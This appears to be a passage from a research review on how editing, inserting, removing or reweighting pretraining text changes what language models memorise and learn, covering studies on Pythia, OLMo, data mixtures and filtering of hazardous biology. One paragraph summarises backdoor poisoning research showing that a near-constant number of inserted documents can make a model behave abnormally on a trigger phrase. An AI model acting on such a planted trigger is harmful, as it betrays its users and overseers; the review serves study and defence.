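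This fits one of the explanations for the partial results on factual knowledge. Leaving an association out of one stretch of text does not erase what the model already learned about it, but training on text that contradicts it can. The pronoun edits contradicted the old pattern by replacing "he" with "she" in documents about the same subjects.

For no obvious reason, changing "okay" to "chicken" also raised accuracy from 13.8% to 23.3% when Wang and colleagues supplied no first word. With a different prompt format, accuracy without a first word fell from 19.6% to 13.3%. They ran training only once for each version of the text, and the spreads they report come from sampling many answers from the same model, so chance differences between runs could explain some of these changes. The change for "Chicken" is much larger, and it recurred when they trained on the full 100 billion tokens of this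 stage.

They also tried the method on an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the text. When "Think duck duck goose" was added to the prompt, the model trained on the edited text gave 17% correct answers, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original text. With "Think step by step", the first model gave 15% and the second 12%, although the edited text no longer contained that phrase.

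## Adding text to the corpus

When researchers remove documents about a real fact, the model may still have learned it from earlier text or from text they missed. Inserting text about something invented avoids this problem. The original corpus contains nothing about an invented government on Mars, for example, so researchers who insert a passage about one know exactly how many copies the model trains on.

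### Count, share and spacing

Researchers state the dose as the number of copies, as a share of the training text, or as the distance between one copy and the next. If n copies of a passage of ℓ tokens are spread evenly over T tokens of training, then

share = nℓ / T and spacing = T / n

Sixteen copies of a 250-token passage, spread evenly through 100 billion tokens, make up 0.000004% of the text and are 6.25 billion tokens apart. In 500 billion tokens, the same sixteen copies make up a fifth as much of the text and are five times as far apart. Putting them all in the last quarter of training reduces the spacing to a quarter without changing their count or share. An experiment that varies only the count, share or spacing can't always show which of the three the model responds to.

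The number of training steps between copies also depends on the batch size. If a copy is inserted every 50,000 sequences, one appears about every 49 steps at Pythia's batch size of 1,024, and every 1,250 steps at a batch size of 40.

### Repetition and exact recall

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much repetition a Pythia model needs before it can reproduce a passage word for word. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, encyclopedia articles, research papers, code and novels published after 2020, and checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. From each Pythia checkpoint they trained a control on the original text of the deduplicated Pile and a second model on the same text with passages inserted at regular intervals. They then prompted the second model with excerpts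 of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest exact continuation it produced.

A single copy of a passage had little effect. Huang and colleagues put a passage into the first batch after step 80,000 and trained for another 200 steps. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the passage, at an average of 12 tokens. In Pythia's original training, batches were eight times as large, sequences were about nine times as long, and the learning rate at that point was about half as high. All three differences would reduce the effect of one copy. Pythia can recite some rare text from the Pile, but earlier checkpoints could often already produce that text or a close variant.

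In the experiments on repeated passages, training continued from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, with a copy of the passage inserted every 50,000 or 10,000 sequences. The larger model memorised longer strings after 20 copies than the smaller one did after 40. In both models, later checkpoints memorised longer strings. The number of repetitions needed for memorisation therefore depends on the model, the checkpoint and the spacing.

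Huang and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each passage. Models were usually worse at reciting the shuffled versions, but when they did memorise one, its probability rose faster during training. Shuffled text starts with a very low probability, so it has more room to improve, but grammar and subject matter don't help a model recite it.

### Where a memorised continuation comes from

If a model stored a passage as a unit, the prompt would retrieve the whole continuation. Huang and colleagues tested this while a model recited. They replaced the activations at each combination of prompt position and layer, one at a time, with activations from unrelated Pile text and checked whether the next token changed.

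Some tokens did not depend on the prompt at all. For example, a closing bracket followed from the opening bracket the model had just produced. The share of tokens that depended on the prompt fell over the continuation. When a token did depend on the prompt, the prompt influenced it mostly through the middle layers, which represent more abstract features than individual words.

In another experiment, they copied activations from the 160-million-parameter model that had memorised the passages into the control model, which had not been trained on those passages. The control model already predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly, so they excluded those tokens. For the rest, copying one layer's activations could make the control model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never the next four.

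They then asked how much of this work the control model's own weights could do. Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. For a given component, let p_out be the success rate when they copied its output, p_in the rate when they copied only its input and let the control model compute the output, and p_none the rate when they copied neither. The share of the component's contribution that the control model can supply is

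R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the three rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be 0.6. In most layers R was above 0.5, so weights that had never trained on the passage accounted for more than half of the effect. In a few components of the lower layers R was about 0.3, and these components probably store more of the information specific to the passages.

The information must still be somewhere in the weights, because the control model can't recite the passages. The results suggest that training on the passages made small changes in many places, and that the model recites them by combining those changes with its ordinary language modelling. This would also explain why later checkpoints recite more, since a better language model needs less information specific to a passage to recite it. However, the transfer experiment covers only a small model and single tokens.

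Blocking one prompt therefore doesn't remove the passage. Huang and colleagues tried three published methods for making a model forget memorised text, using GPT-Neo, an older model also trained on the Pile. Shifting the start of the prompt or swapping in similar words recovered 10 to 15 more tokens on average.

### Invented facts

Reciting a passage is different from knowing what it states. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, including the Martian government. They inserted these passages while continuing to train OLMo models with their original optimizer states. They inserted some passages ten times, once every 100 steps, others in ten different wordings at the same intervals, and the rest only once.

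They tested each passage with 15 incomplete sentences. Five came directly from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining facts from different sentences. They measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct ending.

Each exposure produced a jump in log-probability followed by a decline, and the next exposure built on what was left. The jump was largest for sentences taken from the passage and smallest for those that combined facts. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting as the fraction of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

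R(t) = [score at t − score before the first exposure] / [peak score − score before the first exposure]

If the log-probability was −10 at first, −8 at the peak and −9.5 later, a quarter of the gain remains. They found that

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

A model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, though the formula describes a logarithmic decline.

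The constant a tended to be larger for exact copies than for paraphrases. On sentences taken from the passages, it was 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases in the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of training. Exact copies produced larger jumps, but these faded faster, and both conditions had reached similar levels by step 2,000.

Chang and colleagues infer that there is a limit to how far apart exposures to a fact can be and still help a model learn it. If the gain from one exposure disappears before the next arrives, the model never accumulates enough to state the fact, however long it trains. This could explain why models are poor at obscure facts. But they tested repeated exposure at only one spacing and obtained the limit by extending the fitted line until it reached zero. They also found that cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made each exposure more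 effective at first, but the gain then disappeared much sooner.

### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the corpus directly. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline web text, with and without inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They removed 7,540 corpus documents that matched inserted material, and assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, the texts assigned zero copies serve as a control within the same model.

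The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all the tests, so the number of copies alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises. The inserted text's share of the corpus and the spacing between copies both changed by a factor of five, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

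The apparent threshold also depended on the measure. For passages from Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave a detectably higher probability to text with four copies, but exact recall rose only at 16 copies. When four copies are placed at random, the last one falls on average 20 billion tokens before the end of training, so some trace of the text evidently survives that long even if the model can't recite it.

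Wei and colleagues also compared exact copies of invented biographies with paraphrases. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying a detail when given only the person's name. This agrees with the slower forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed. On MMLU, though, training on paraphrased questions did not help the model answer the originals.

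Poisoning, by contrast, seems to depend more on the number of inserted documents than on their share of the corpus. In these experiments, researchers insert documents that train a model to behave abnormally when it meets a particular phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed hardly grew as the corpus and the model became larger. Their share of the text could therefore shrink a great deal, so even a tiny share shouldn't be assumed harmless. This may be because the phrase is absent from the rest of the corpus, so no other text weakens the association, whereas a passage about an ordinary subject competes with much other text. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer copies, which would offset some of the dilution.

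### Whether the position in training matters

Biderman and colleagues found memorised text spread evenly through Pythia's training, which suggests that order hardly matters, but experiments with inserted text suggest that it does. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with all copies of the inserted text confined to one quarter of training. The final model showed no memorisation of the copies when they came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter it memorised more than a model that saw them throughout training. The copies were spaced the same way in every quarter, so spacing can't explain the difference.

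Wei and colleagues tested the model at the end of training, so their result combines how much it learned when it saw the added text with how much it forgot afterwards. Huang and colleagues tested their models soon after the last copy, which mostly leaves out forgetting, and still found an advantage for later checkpoints. However, they used the same learning rate at every checkpoint, while the rate in the original run was higher at step 10,000 than at step 80,000. Huang and colleagues also found that higher rates increase memorisation, so the advantage could be smaller in actual training.

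Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that later checkpoints gained no more from each exposure than earlier ones. Their checkpoints range from 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, while the latest checkpoint in the Pythia experiment on repeated passages, step 80,000, comes after about 168 billion. Models may improve at absorbing text early in training and then level off. The two studies also use different measures, and a model that already predicts most of a sentence can recite a longer stretch after the same gain in log-probability.

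Position matters for text whose copies all fall in one period of the run. These results are therefore consistent with the even spread in Pythia, where most recited text has copies throughout the run.

### Ten experiments in one run

Training a model from scratch for each of these questions would be expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single run in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and changed 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8%. The published model had the same initial weights and was trained on the same batches apart from the changes, so it serves as the control run. They ended both models' training with the same reduction in learning rate.

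One experiment added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the corpus. It repeated 8,000 questions four times, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times, and left out 10,000. Accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on questions repeated four times than on those left out, and 19 points higher on questions repeated 144 times. The effect was larger in larger models.

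The added answers apparently did not help with the other questions, which would have made this comparison understate contamination. The model scored 55.15% on the 10,000 held-out questions, and the control run scored 55.51%. Wei and colleagues likewise found that inserting test questions mostly did not improve answers to new ones. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word refers to, accuracy was lower on contaminated questions in a new format than on questions the model had never seen.

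Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted some questions only during an early part of the run. Most of the effect had faded by the end, but it was still detectable for questions with four or 144 copies, though not for those with intermediate numbers. They attribute this pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

Another experiment reversed the usual procedure. Instead of choosing a dose and measuring what the model learned, Bordt and Pawelczyk chose a level of knowledge and let a program adjust the dose. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented passages and produced 10,000 paraphrases of each. The program then repeated the following cycle every 1,000 steps:

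1. Measure the probability that the model gives to correct answers about the passages.
2. Compare it with a target that rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.08 over the run.
3. Double the number of inserted texts if the probability is more than 5% below the target, and halve it if the probability is more than 5% above.

The number had been swinging widely, so they later limited how much it could change at once. The final probability was 0.05, below the target, and the model answered 25% of questions about the passages correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, about 0.003% of the training text for each passage.

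That figure is a poor estimate of the smallest amount of inserted text that would be enough. The program had to keep the model close to the target throughout training, and the model kept forgetting what it had learned early. Inserting text only near the end might have achieved the same result with much less text. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that text generated by a small language model may be less informative than natural text.

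Added text can also teach a procedure. One experiment replaced 0.09% of the corpus with artificial arithmetic word problems that took up to ten steps to solve. On new five-step problems, the model's accuracy was 51.5%, against 5.8% for the control run. On 12-step problems, longer than any in training, it was 6.4% against 2.6%. Guessing gives 4.3%, so the model generalized only slightly to longer problems.

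Bordt and Pawelczyk ran two further experiments related to exact recall. In the first, they added short strings to conversations and tested whether the model's loss could be used to tell which conversations it had trained on. Adding a rare token made the conversations easier to identify than adding a random one. In the second, they removed every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that the published model could complete. A new model trained without those copies still completed 74.4% of the sequences. Many of these came from software licences and other standard text, so close variants probably remained.

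### Testing whether experiments interfere

Experiments can validly share a training run only if they don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each one, such as accuracy on its test questions, has the same probability distribution whether that experiment runs alone or alongside any combination of the others.

Checking every combination of ten experiments would take far more training than running each one separately. The researchers instead started from a checkpoint of the published model and trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the text replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table with a row for each kind of added text and a column for each outcome. A final row gives the outcomes when all the material is added together. If the experiments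 interfered with each other, adding text for one would change an outcome that belongs to another.

The researchers checked whether the test could detect interference by applying it to benchmarks, which share subject matter and sometimes similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The researchers found no significant effects among the experiments themselves, and tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

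They judged significance against each score's natural variation. They trained for 2,000 steps without any changes, recorded the scores every 100 steps, and used the gap between each score's highest and lowest values as the margin on either side. This is a cautious standard for claiming an effect, but it makes small interactions easy to miss. A 100-step test also can't rule out effects that build up over 100,000 steps, and it doesn't work for the experiment on removed sequences, because the checkpoint had already trained on them.

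Wei and colleagues made a more direct check by training three separate 1-billion-parameter models: one with only the book passages and other copyright material, one with only the personal data, and one with only the test questions. Each matched the combined model on its own kind of text. The check covered a full training run but only three broad groups of text.

The combined run also had little effect on general performance, with a loss on held-out text of 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the control run. But all ten results come from one training run at each model size, so any chance variation in that run affects all of them.

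### Adding toxic text

The insertions described so far make up tiny shares of the corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues changed the mixture itself. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4 combined with different proportions of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive language. C4's word-list filter makes it a fairly clean starting point.

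Li and colleagues looked at how the models represented toxicity. In many language models, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along that direction makes the concept more or less prominent. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for other concepts, reducing toxicity also disturbs the other concepts. Li and colleagues found that this overlap decreased as the share of toxic text in the training data grew.

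The models trained on more toxic text also produced more of it without intervention. But when Li and colleagues shifted the activations away from toxicity during generation, these models had a better trade-off between reducing toxic output and keeping their general ability. A model that has seen few toxic examples may not represent toxicity separately, which would make it harder to target by shifting activations.

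Posts from 4chan differ from C4 pages in style and subject as well as toxicity, so some of the change could come from exposure to informal arguments between strangers. Adding a similar amount of polite forum text would help separate this effect from that of toxicity. The benefit also depends on applying the correction afterwards, because without it the added text makes the model more toxic.

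## Removing or down-weighting text

Removing text about a real subject is less reliable than adding text about an invented one, because deleting documents doesn't always delete the information in them. A fact may survive in a paraphrase or a copy that the search missed, or a model may infer it from the remaining text. For example, a model could infer that Athens is the capital of Greece if one page describes the Parthenon as a temple in Athens and another describes it as a temple in the capital of Greece.

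An imperfect search misses more documents when the subject is common. A search that finds 95% of the documents stating a fact will miss one if there are 20 and 500 if there are 10,000, and 500 may be enough for a model to learn the fact anyway.

Down-weighting text may not remove any information. ArXiv papers appear twice in each pass through the Pile, so a researcher could halve their appearances and still keep every paper. Whether a researcher removes text or down-weights it, the rest of the corpus takes up a larger share of training.

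### Dropping one domain at a time

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the Pile and sorted its 22 domains into nine groups. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on all nine groups and nine more models that each left out a different group. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further for a particular task) to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets. The table shows changes in score relative to the model trained on all nine groups.

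| Group removed | Share of text removed | Average | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −3.1 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.9 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.3 |
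| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −5.3 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.7 |

The amount of text removed doesn't explain the pattern. Removing code and mathematics cut the corpus by 19% and hardly changed the average, while removing books cut it by 7% and lowered the average by 2.7. The test questions don't require programming, so they may not show the harm from removing code.

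Removing the academic papers slightly raised scores on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues think that plenty of academic information remained because web pages and books cover so many topics. PubMed seems harder to replace, since removing it lowered biomedical scores more than removing any other group did.

They didn't search the remaining text to check this explanation, but another study supports it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five corpora, including the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia. The rank correlations of these counts between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one corpus tends to be common in the others. Dropping a single source therefore mostly removes facts that other sources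 also cover.

Many of the differences of a point or two in the table are probably noise, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. All nine models did worse than the full model on web questions, and even the one that lost only 1.2% of its text scored 3.7 points lower. The full model may just have done unusually well on those questions. The results also come only from fine-tuned models and may not apply to models that answer from a prompt alone.

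Across the same nine models, removing Common Crawl, OpenWebText2 or the books made a model less likely to produce toxic language but worse at recognising it. Removing Wikipedia made toxic output more common, perhaps because the remaining text was less neutral on average.

### Learning new domain shares

Instead of dropping a domain, researchers can let an algorithm decide how much of it to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, took the Pile's default shares as their starting point and adjusted them in three steps:

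1. Train a small reference model on the default shares.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, while shifting weight toward the domains where it lags furthest behind the reference model.
3. Average the weights over the proxy's training run and use them to train a large model.

The measure of lag is the excess loss. For domain i, it is the average over tokens of

max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0)

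At each step, the algorithm multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two domains start at 50% each and have excess losses of 0.2 and 0, their weights become about 55% and 45%. A small correction keeps any weight from reaching zero. Very easy text gets little weight because the proxy learns it quickly, and nearly random text gets little weight because the reference model can't predict it either.

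Xie and colleagues used models of 280 million parameters for the first two steps. The table gives the shares by tokens for some domains.

| Domain | Default share | Learned share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
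| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The default shares here differ from those Gao and colleagues published. Wikipedia's default share is six times its share by bytes. Xie and colleagues note that token shares depend on the tokenizer, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Stack Exchange and PubMed Abstracts, which also have short documents, are well above their byte shares too, so how the shares were counted probably matters. The baseline in this experiment is therefore not quite the mixture Pythia was trained on.

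An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the learned shares scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher over five tasks than one trained on the default shares. It matched the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its perplexity was lower on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share.

ArXiv's share fell by 97%, to 0.36%, yet the model got better at predicting arXiv papers. That doesn't make the papers unnecessary, because the large model still trained on nearly 380 million tokens of arXiv text out of about 105 billion. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that what a model learns from the domains in between carries over to the rest.

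The learned shares also depended on the proxy. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText2 instead of Pile-CC. The learned shares are therefore poor evidence of how much each domain contributes.

### What later work on mixtures confirmed and revised

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of the Pile's proportions much more broadly. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, every one on a different random mixture of the 17 domains still available in the "uncopyrighted" copy. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict loss on Pile-CC from the domain shares. They used it to rank 64 mixtures on which they had also trained 1-billion-parameter models, for 25 times as many tokens. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by the larger models' actual losses.

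A linear formula, which adds a separate effect for each domain, reached 0.88 on the same test. Decision trees, which can represent interactions between domains, produced the higher figure. The effect of removing a domain therefore depends partly on what else is in the corpus.

Among the 64 larger models, HellaSwag scores ranged from 33.0 to 43.4, while SIQA scores ranged only from 32.4 to 33.9. Comparing the best and worst of 64 models exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the difference between the two benchmarks suggests that data proportions matter a lot for some abilities and very little for others. Liu and colleagues also found that web text, rather than Wikipedia, had the strongest positive correlation with benchmark scores. This agrees with the large loss from dropping Common Crawl and with the heavy weight that DoReMi gave to Pile-CC.

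Other researchers have found that algorithms for choosing data proportions are less reliable than the first results suggested. *Aioli* (Chen, 2024) compared several of them with stratified sampling, a simple method that draws from every group of data in fixed proportions. None of the existing methods consistently achieved better average perplexity than stratified sampling, and some results were up to 6.9 points worse.

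In *Chameleon*, Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025) report that DoReMi's weights fluctuate considerably during training. They instead derived weights from how similar the domains are in a small model's activations. On SlimPajama, a seven-domain corpus, this gave lower perplexity than DoReMi with about a tenth of the compute. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes the fluctuation to noisy losses and notes that an algorithm may have to go through much of the corpus before its weights settle.

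Experiments still usually use a corpus's own proportions as the point of comparison. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for such experiments, uses them both as the baseline and as the initial weights for methods that adjust the mixture during training. These studies consistently support including plenty of varied web text, but not the exact share that any one algorithm assigns to a domain.

### Removing the documents behind chosen questions

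Removing individual documents allows a more specific test than dropping a domain. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier to rate the quality of every page in C4, then trained one model without the lowest-rated 27% of the text and another without the highest-rated 27%. Average scores on the question sets rose by 1.2 for the first model and fell by 3.1 for the second. They removed the same amount of text each time, so the difference must come from which pages they removed.

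Kandpal and colleagues investigated whether models answer questions about common facts better because the training text contains more documents about them. They found a strong correlation between accuracy and the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, went from 25% to over 55% correct on TriviaQA as that number rose from ten to 10,000. In a similar test, people did best on questions with few relevant documents, so the rarer questions were not harder for them.

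To test for a causal effect, they grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in C4: one to ten, ten to 100, and so on. They chose 100 questions from each group and deleted every document that contained both the question's main term and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these would be documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining text and compared it with one trained on all of C4.

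Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. This supports a causal link, but each model made one pass through its data, so the second trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues addressed this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed. A model that is worse overall could still lose accuracy on those questions, mainly on the common ones, because both models already did badly on the rare ones and had little room to get worse. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30% deleted would separate the effect of removing relevant documents from the effect of training on less data.

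The researchers checked their document search by reading one matched document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful. Much of the deleted text was therefore irrelevant to the questions.

This check shows how many of the deleted documents were relevant, but not how many relevant documents the search missed. The search recognised different names for the same person or place, so it would catch some paraphrases that exact matching would miss. It would not catch a passage that identifies Dante only as "the author of the *Divine Comedy*" unless the software linked that phrase to him.

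Documents that contain only one of the two terms seem to matter much less. When the question and answer terms appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of either term alone no longer correlated with accuracy. This makes it less likely that models infer the right answers from scattered mentions, at least for rare facts. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced matching documents over a short stretch of training and found that models kept much more of their accuracy, but those models had already trained on earlier, unedited text.

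### Filtering out a subject before training

For a safety application, the main concern is the information that remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of hazardous biology if its developers filter the subject out of the training text. Its models have the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the same size, but their training data was web text from DCLM, followed by a smaller final stage of selected data.

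The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage, and only 5.0% were dropped. Flagged documents classified as harmless replaced them, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

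All the models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered ones made slightly more than one pass over their smaller corpora to reach that total, so a shorter training run can't explain the results, though it might explain those of the C4 experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on a public biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but not noticeably worse on tests of other subjects. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original biology test, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a model could score well without the knowledge. They therefore dropped all questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

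A model could score low even if it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, and the models' scores stayed as low as before. The same training quickly reversed the effect of a method that suppresses knowledge after ordinary training. This suggests that filtering had prevented the models from learning most of the relevant facts.

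The filtered models still did well on questions about such facts when given a passage that contained the answer. They had evidently learned to read scientific text from the rest of the corpus. Filtering removed specific knowledge but not the ability to use it, so it offers limited protection when a model can search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false text about the filtered subjects, expecting their test scores to fall further. The scores of filtered models often rose instead. The false text can't have taught the models many correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it helped the models guess from superficial cues. Small changes in scores on this test are therefore weak evidence about knowledge.

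The result may not carry over to general behaviour such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on text filtered for toxicity are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect the difference lies in how precise the knowledge is. A technical fact comes from a small set of documents, while an insulting tone requires no particular fact and could develop from all kinds of ordinary text.

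### Replacing patterns inside documents

Some patterns occur in nearly every document, so researchers can't study them by removing whole documents. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied one such pattern in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. They thought it might explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a model given "happy: sad, hot: cold, tall:" may continue with "short".

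Ordinary text rarely contains lists like this, but it often contains parallel structures, which are two phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. A medical abstract might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a sentence later, "infant mortality in 2013". Chen and colleagues reasoned that if two phrases follow the same template, practice on the first should help a model predict the second. They took a small GPT-2 model with weights w, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase to get new weights w′, and calculated

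strength = log p(x | c, w′) − log p(x | c, w)

where x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text just before it. If the probability of x rises from 10% to 12%, the strength is 0.18. Scoring each pair separately would have taken too long, so they trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. On a sample of 10,000 passages, the scores from this shortcut correlated with the exact ones at 0.71.

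They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, changing 5% to 20% of the data. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. They continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on each version of OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's original web training data, and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word. The table shows accuracy above chance for the three larger models.

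| Model | Original text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced | Other long-range links replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million parameters | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| 744 million parameters | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

Averaged over all four model sizes, replacing parallel structures reduced accuracy by 51.1% of its original value, while replacing random tokens reduced it by 1.5%. Random replacement did not lower accuracy at every size, and it raised the scores of the two largest models. These changes are much smaller than the gap between the two kinds of replacement.

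Replacing parallel structures mainly damaged the models' ability to work out a task from the prompt, rather than their ability to do the task. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, those trained with parallel structures replaced did about as well as those trained with random tokens replaced. The largest model scored 62.4% and 62.1%, respectively.

Another possible explanation is that the noise replaced words that earlier text often helps a model predict, which could teach the model to ignore distant text in general. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced words that depended on distant text but were not part of a strong parallel structure. Accuracy fell by only 17.5% on average (last column of the table), so learning to ignore distant text accounts for at most part of the effect.

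They also checked whether the effect came only from exact repetition, the simplest kind of parallel structure. When they left repeated phrases intact and replaced only the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Accuracy on copying the input fell by 81.8%, even though the text still contained all its repetitions. Models apparently learn part of the general skill of pattern matching from phrases that are similar but not identical.

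GPT-2 had already learned from parallel structures before the experiment began, so Chen and colleagues used random replacement to make it unlearn them. Skipping those tokens in training would have left the existing ability in place. The edit is therefore closer to contradicting a pattern than to removing it, as when Wang and colleagues gave "Okay" a new role. The experiment is good evidence that in-context learning depends on parallel structures in the later text, but it remains untested whether a model trained from scratch without them would develop the ability.

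## Estimating how model parts respond to small shifts away from the Pile

Retraining experiments require a new training run for each question about the data. Baker and colleagues use a single trained model to estimate something narrower, which is how fast a property of one attention head would begin to change if the Pile contained slightly more GitHub code or legal text. The name for this rate, susceptibility, comes from physics, where it measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field.

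### A distribution over weights

A rate of change requires something that varies smoothly with the data. Baker and colleagues use the posterior from Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights in which settings with a lower loss are more probable. When the text changes a little, the loss of every setting changes a little, so the distribution also shifts a little. The weights from a single training run are a poor choice because two runs on almost identical text can produce different weights by chance.

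Nobody can compute the full posterior of a language model. Baker and colleagues therefore use a local version centred on the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

L(w) is the loss on the reference distribution. The first term makes weights with a lower loss more probable, and nβ sets the strength of this effect. The second makes weights less probable the further they are from w*, to a degree set by γ. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these values, if two settings of the weights are equally far from w* and one has a loss 0.1 higher, that setting is about 5% as probable as the other.

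They draw samples from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

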